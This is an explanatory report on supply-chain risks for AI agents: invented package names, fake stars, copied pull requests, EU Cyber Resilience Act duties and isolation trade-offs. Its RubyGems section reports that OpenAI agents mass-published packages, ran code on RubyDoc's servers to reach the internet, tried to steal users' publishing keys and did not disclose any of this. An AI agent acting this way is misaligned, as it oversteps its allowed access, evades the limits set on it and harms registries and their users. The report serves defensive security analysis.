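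The best-known study of invented package names, *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025), checked every package called for in 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples written by 16 models. About 19.7% of the packages did not exist. The average was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, and the models invented 205,474 different names in all. The researchers then ran a selection of the prompts that had produced invented names ten more times each, and 43% of those names came back every time. This makes the attack practical, because an attacker can ask a popular model the same questions and see which names recur.

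Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to the models people use in agents now. An agent can also look up a package name in the registry before installing it, which a person copying code from a chat window might not do. This catches names that nobody has registered, but once an attacker has registered the invented name, the lookup finds a real package and seems to confirm the model's choice.

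Checking that a package exists is not enough, so the agent or its owner can also check its age, its publisher and whether a trusted project's documentation refers to it. A cooldown adds little here, since an attacker can register a recurring name months in advance.

### Packages that agents publish

Agents can also add packages to a registry. In May 2026 they did so on a large scale at RubyGems, the registry for the programming language Ruby. RubyGems stopped accepting new users on 12 May, reopened registration on 16 May and removed more than 500 malicious packages. Security companies were puzzled because many of the packages collected public council documents from British local government websites.

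*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributes the uploads to AI agents running inside OpenAI. It dates the first package to 5 May and counts more than 2,000 on 11 and 12 May. Another five followed later that month, and 83 on 18 June. RubyGems' lower figure may cover only the packages it classed as malicious.

Their evidence varies in strength. Hundreds of package names contained "oai", and 15 packages listed it as the author, but anyone can enter any name, as the TanStack attacker did with "claude". A commercial detector classified the packages it was given as AI-written, but that would not show that they came from OpenAI. More convincing is the overlap with an earlier incident, in which OpenAI's agents used a little-known German wiki as a message board while looking up information on the web. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI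 Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026), the June packages requested 49 of the same files as the wiki agents, and 1,397 packages mentioned a web-reading service that those agents had used heavily.

OpenAI then largely settled the question. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* quotes its statement that "our agents used the RubyGems platform to access the internet" for harmless tasks. RubyGems was more cautious. According to *OpenAI ajanları sınırı aştı 500’den fazla zararlı paket kaldırıldı*, in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, the registry's own data could not prove that AI agents had made the packages.

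The agents were apparently trying to reach the internet. RubyDoc, a separate service, automatically builds documentation for new Ruby packages, and the agents used that process to run their own code on its servers and fetch web pages. They then stored some of the results in further packages. These packages posed little direct risk to Ruby programmers, who had no reason to install a package named "oaibx0092307".

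In the more serious part of the incident, the agents tried to exploit an undiscovered flaw in RubyGems to steal users' publishing keys, according to Kitts and colleagues. With such a key, an agent could have released a new version of a package that people already trusted, as the attackers did with LiteLLM. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* quotes the researchers' finding that the method could have worked under particular conditions. The flaw came to light only in July. RubyGems found no evidence that anyone had obtained a key this way, though the researchers could not rule it out.

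OpenAI's statement, as Infosecurity Magazine quotes it, does not mention the attempted theft. Without the agents' internal records, outsiders can't tell why the agents tried it or whether anyone at OpenAI noticed at the time. People in the Ruby community told the researchers that OpenAI had never informed them of its role.

Registries assume that a person decided to publish each package, even if an automated job uploads it. In this case, no person appears to have chosen the packages, and the agents opened many accounts. Provenance doesn't record intent, so it would not have shown whether a person chose them. The registry stopped the agents by blocking accounts and closing registration for four days, which also kept out new human users.

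## Deciding whether to trust and how to limit the damage

Even a careful user can check only a small part of the code an agent runs and has to trust the project for the rest. Someone who verifies the publisher of an OpenClaw release and then lets the program read their email is trusting the maintainers and the publishers of about 300 packages, and is exposed to anyone who later takes over one of those publishers' accounts.

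A review, audit or attestation applies to one version of the code, and the next release may differ. The maintainers' past behaviour is some guide to future releases, but it doesn't show that today's version is clean. Honest maintainers can also lose control of their accounts, as the Axios maintainer did, so their honesty isn't evidence that they protect their credentials well.

### Stars and downloads

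Anyone can buy GitHub stars, often in batches of 50 or 100. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) estimates how common this is by searching GitHub's public records for two patterns. The first is accounts that star a single repository and then do almost nothing else. The second is groups of at least 50 accounts that star the same ten or more repositories, with at least half the group starring each one within 30 days.

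One study found about six million suspected fake stars on GitHub between July 2019 and December 2024. They never exceeded about 1% of a month's stars, but at the peak, in July 2024, 16.66% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month had suspected fake-star campaigns. Most of the repositories with suspected campaigns were short-lived and probably spread malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Among those still online, AI projects were the largest group after spam. The detection method can wrongly flag honest projects, but about 90% of the flagged repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample.

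The data end almost a year before OpenClaw began, so they don't cover its 388,000 stars. Even genuine stars are weak evidence of security, since OpenClaw already had about 200,000 around the time of its three high-impact advisories in February. He and colleagues advise against using star counts alone for high-stakes decisions, such as adopting a package.

Download counts are closer to actual use, but they include downloads by automated builds. OpenClaw's foundation reports 4.5 million "new claws" a week without defining the term. If each were a new user, the project would gain 234 million users a year at that rate, so the figure probably includes repeated or automated installations. A high download count also makes a package more attractive to attackers.

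### Contributors who copied other people's work

A record of accepted changes should be better evidence than a star, because a maintainer had to approve each change. OpenClaw had badges showing how many of a contributor's pull requests the maintainers had merged. Vincent Koc, the foundation's chief architect, told GitHub that the maintainers read these counts as a sign of trust, and that some people began duplicating other contributors' pull requests to raise their own counts. The maintainers then had to work out which was the original.

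Copying someone else's pull request works because the copy fixes the problem just as well. A busy maintainer who merges it credits the wrong person, so the number of merged pull requests measures persistence more than skill. GitHub's article mentions no case in which someone used a record built this way to plant malware, but the xz attacker had become a maintainer before hiding the backdoor. Maintainers can reasonably use a contributor's record to decide what to read first, but they should not use it to decide how carefully to read a change to the code that handles passwords.

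The total number of contributors is also a weak signal. Version 2.0 of OpenClaw had 933, but most of them can't publish a release. The number of people who can is more useful. A project may stall if its only publisher leaves, but each additional publisher gives an attacker another account to try.

### Companies and foundations

A large company has security staff and a reputation to protect, and it will probably still exist next year. These advantages don't stop an attacker who can publish under its name, as Microsoft's users found in May and again in November.

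A company's use of a project is weaker evidence for trusting it than the company's ownership of it. Microsoft has announced Scout, a set of agents that use OpenClaw's technology with Microsoft's own security controls. This suggests that Microsoft considers OpenClaw usable with those controls, but someone who installs the ordinary npm package doesn't get them.

A foundation mainly protects a project's continuity. OpenClaw's foundation says it exists to keep the program open, independent and under the MIT licence, so that people can rely on it being available in the long term. It also pays maintainers, and Tencent has contributed full-time staff whose work includes security. These are good reasons to expect that someone will fix flaws.

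OpenClaw's ties to OpenAI weaken the case for expecting it to be independent. When OpenAI hired Steinberger in February, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "continue to support" the project, according to *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026). Steinberger now leads a team at OpenAI that works on OpenClaw and also makes the project's technical decisions. The foundation says it aims to be neutral ground for every AI company, and OpenAI has promised to respect that. Users have to rely on that promise because Steinberger works for both.

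### Past flaws and how the project responded

For a popular young agent, an empty list of security advisories would be a worse sign than a long one, since it would probably mean that nobody was looking or that the maintainers weren't publishing what they found. OpenClaw's 469 advisories by April show that its code had many flaws and that its maintainers disclosed them. A user can learn more than the total shows by opening two or three of the severe ones and checking how long the fix took and whether the same kind of flaw keeps coming back.

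How a project responds to an attack shows how it will probably handle the next one. TanStack described its own mistakes on the day of its attack, whereas Microsoft had still not explained the Agent Framework attack eight days later. Microsoft may have had good reasons, such as a continuing investigation, but its users had less information.

Response speed alone can be misleading. A rushed fix can break working code, and withdrawing a malicious package doesn't fix the weakness that let it in, as the second misuse of a durabletask contributor's account showed.

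### Who answers for the harm

People who install free software usually have little claim against its authors. The MIT licence, which OpenClaw uses, provides the software "as is" and excludes the authors' liability for damage. Someone whose agent leaks their passwords would have to show that the disclaimer doesn't apply, and national laws differ on when such disclaimers apply.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) adds public duties that a licence can't waive and that depend on a person's role. It covers installed software that connects to a device or network, if someone supplies it commercially in the EU.

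| Role | Duties | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, such as a company selling an agent | Report attacks since 11 September 2026, and meet the security requirements from 11 December 2027 | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Open-source steward, an organisation that gives lasting support to free software meant for commercial use | From 11 December 2027, keep a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some attacks | None intended |
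| Individual who publishes free software without monetising it | None | None |
| Contributor who doesn't control releases | None | None |
| Registry that only hosts packages | None from hosting alone | None |

"None intended" reflects a drafting flaw in the Act. It exempts stewards from fines for "any infringement", but the exemption lists only certain paragraphs and omits the one that sets the largest fines. The same clause exempts small companies from fines for missing the first reporting deadline, which are also set in the omitted paragraph. Limiting the clause to the listed paragraphs would make that part pointless, so lawmakers probably meant to exempt stewards from all fines. Authorities can still order stewards to correct their failings, as OpenSSF's *OSS Stewards Obligations Checklist* notes.

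#### Reporting an attack

A manufacturer must report when it learns that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in its product or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. An incident counts as severe if it could put malicious code into the product or onto users' systems, so a hijacked package would normally qualify. The manufacturer notifies a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency:

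1. It sends an early warning within 24 hours.
2. It sends a fuller notification within 72 hours.
3. It sends a final report within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident.

The manufacturer must also inform the affected users. The 24-hour reporting period starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, which the European Commission interprets as being reasonably certain of it after an initial assessment. ENISA's reporting platform opened on 11 September but does not yet record when the manufacturer became aware, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), so companies need their own records to show that they reported in time.

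Stewards have a narrower reporting duty, which starts only in December 2027. They must report a severe incident only to the extent that it affects systems they provide for developing the software. If an attacker uploaded a malicious package straight to npm with a token stolen from a maintainer's laptop, a foundation might not have to report it.

#### What counts as commercial

According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's July guidance, a supplier that charges for its software is a manufacturer. A supplier can also become one by using free software to make money from other products, or by requiring users' personal data for reasons unrelated to security or compatibility. Having a donation link, even if donations exceed costs, or offering optional paid support does not make a supplier a manufacturer. An organisation with a free and a paid version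 is the manufacturer of the paid one and has a steward's duties for the free one.

The guidance is more lenient on donations and support than the Act's introduction, which lists donations above costs and support fees above costs as possible signs of commercial activity. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* adds that the Commission did not say whether organisations that give only incidental support count as stewards.

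Based on the facts it has published, OpenClaw's foundation looks like a steward, since it gives lasting support to free software that companies build into products. A company that sells an agent built on OpenClaw is a manufacturer. It must take reasonable care in choosing outside components, including free ones, and when it finds a vulnerability in one, it must tell the maintainers and share any fix it writes. Calling the product a beta doesn't remove these duties, because the Act allows unfinished software that falls short of the requirements only for a limited test period and with a visible notice.

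Agent Framework is harder to classify. Microsoft gives the package away, but it could count as commercial if Microsoft uses it to sell cloud services. If it counts as commercial and Microsoft learned of the attack on 17 November, Microsoft's final report is due by about 20 December and must name the likely root cause. The report would go to the authorities, though, and users might never see it.

For someone who installs a free agent at home, the Act helps mostly indirectly, by requiring companies to share fixes. An EU directive on defective products makes manufacturers liable for damage even when they were not at fault, but a user is unlikely to recover much from a volunteer who gives software away. In practice the user bears most of the loss, so it makes sense to limit it in advance.

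### "Run it in isolation and provenance no longer matters"

Isolation means running a program where it can't reach the rest of the computer, for example in a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer inside the real one. The argument is that if malware can't reach anything, it doesn't matter who wrote the program. It depends on four premises:

1. The barrier holds.
2. Nothing inside the barrier is worth stealing.
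3. Nothing harmful can get out.
4. Whatever the user takes out is safe to use.

The barrier can be strong only if something other than the agent enforces it, because a tampered OpenClaw could change its own settings. Many users never set one up. JFrog searched Shodan, an index of internet-connected devices, and found thousands of OpenClaw agents that anyone could reach. The project's defaults are also a compromise. The maintainers told GitHub that users complained about tighter restrictions on the agent's workspace, while looser ones risked security incidents.

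The second premise is false for any useful agent. An assistant that answers email needs access to the mailbox, and a virtual machine doesn't protect the mailbox from a program that holds the mailbox's access token. The token works from anywhere, so a thief who copies it doesn't need to break out of the virtual machine.

Blocking outbound traffic helps with the third premise. A firewall that allowed connections only to approved services would have kept the Agent Framework malware from sending out the credentials it collected. But an email agent must be able to send email, so malware inside it could email stolen data to the attacker. It could also do harm without sending anything out, by deleting messages or writing to the user's contacts.

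The fourth premise is easy to forget. If the agent writes code in a sandbox and the user runs it elsewhere, the sandbox no longer protects the user. The tampered files in TanStack's cache similarly passed from one build job to another.

Short-lived credentials also limit the loss. A key that expires within an hour is useless to a thief the next day, but it gives little protection against malware that acts at once, as TanStack's did. Some malware also requests new credentials. Eric Paulsen of Coder, a company that sells development environments, told Help Net Security that a build system able to request new access tokens "is itself a credential". Replacing stored passwords after such an attack is not enough, because tokens the attacker already has may keep working and the machine may still have the right to request more. The victim also has to review those rights.

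Isolation therefore reduces what an attacker can take, while provenance and the other checks reduce the chance that the agent contains malicious code. After an attack, provenance and version records also help the owner of an isolated agent find out whether it ever ran a malicious version, and so whether to replace its credentials.

The best way to reduce the loss further is to give the agent less access. The owner can let it read a calendar but not change it, have it draft messages for a person to send, or give it its own mailbox that receives only the mail the owner forwards. Each restriction makes the agent a little less useful, so the owner has to decide which tasks justify the access they need.

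### One agent on three machines

Suppose Lena is considering a six-month-old agent with 300 dependencies and a new release every two days. She could install it on a spare computer, her personal laptop or her company's build server. The possible loss differs greatly between these machines, even though the code is the same.

A rough calculation shows how much checking makes sense on each machine. Suppose the chance of installing a malicious version within a year is 1%, and that an attack would cost €100 on the spare computer, €20,000 on the laptop and €5 million on the build server. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real chance. The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the cost, which gives €1, €200 and €50,000 a year. A check that halved the risk would be worth 50 cents, €100 or €25,000 a year. Lena can start with the cheapest checks and stop when the next one costs more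 than it is expected to save.

| Check | Rough time | Result that should stop her | What a good result justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the install link from the project's own site and compare the publisher's name | 5 minutes | The names don't match | Believing that this is the project she meant to install |
| Search for recent attacks and advisories on that version | 10 minutes | A reported compromise, or a severe flaw with no fix | Believing that nobody has reported a serious problem yet |
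| Choose a release a few days old and set a cooldown for its dependencies | 10 minutes | The installer works only with packages published that day | Expecting that others have had time to find obvious malware |
| Compare its attestations with those of earlier releases | 15 minutes | An attestation is newly missing or names another repository | Believing that the project's own pipeline built it |
| Read how the maintainers handled two severe flaws | 1 hour | They left reports unanswered for months | Expecting a fix when the next flaw appears |
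| Audit the dependencies | 1 hour | Known malware | Believing that nobody has reported malware in these versions |
| Run it in a virtual machine with fake accounts and record its connections | Half a day | A connection that nobody can explain | Knowing what access ordinary use needs |
| Have an expert read the code that handles messages and credentials | Days or weeks | A flaw that a stranger's message could trigger | Relying on that code in that version |

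The commands for checking attestations and auditing dependencies work best on an installed copy, so users should install the software in a virtual machine they can delete.

Suppose the agent passes the first three checks. The project has never published attestations, so their absence is not a warning sign, but no outside evidence shows how it built the package. The maintainers fixed both severe flaws within a few days. The audit finds no malware but a dozen vulnerabilities, most of them in code the agent seems never to run.

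She can run the agent on the spare computer after the first three checks, which take less than half an hour. She should wipe the computer first, connect it to a guest network so that it can't reach her other devices, and give the agent no personal accounts. The agent still needs a key to a language model, so she should set a spending limit on it. If the agent is malicious, she loses at most the spending limit and an afternoon reinstalling the system, although an attacker could use the computer to attack other people until she notices.

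An ordinary installation on the laptop is too risky, because her browser holds logged-in sessions for her bank and her work, and any program running under her account can probably read many of her files. She could reasonably run the agent in a virtual machine on the laptop after all the checks up to and including the trial with fake accounts. She would start by giving it a separate mailbox and read-only access to a calendar, and add access when a task needs it. If she doesn't want to maintain a virtual machine, the spare computer is the better choice.

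The agent is too risky to run on the build server, and more checks of the same kind wouldn't change that. Even an expert's review would cover only one version of a program that changes every two days. The server holds the credentials for publishing the company's software, so one bad dependency could reach every customer, as LiteLLM found when a security scanner ran in the same environment as its publishing tokens. If the company sells software in the EU, such an attack could also start the 24-hour reporting deadline.

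The company can still use the agent for development work on a different machine. It would start a fresh machine for each task and delete it afterwards, install only approved versions from an internal copy of the registry, and block connections to any address not on an approved list. These measures are close to Paulsen's advice for build systems. The machine would hold no publishing credentials, and the agent's code would arrive as a pull request for a person to review.

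Lena's answers can become outdated. The cooldown covers routine updates, but she should repeat the checks if the project changes its owner or name, or publishes a release without its usual records. She should also keep a list of every account and key the agent can use, with the page where she can cancel each one, so that she can quickly cut off its access if a release turns out to be malicious.
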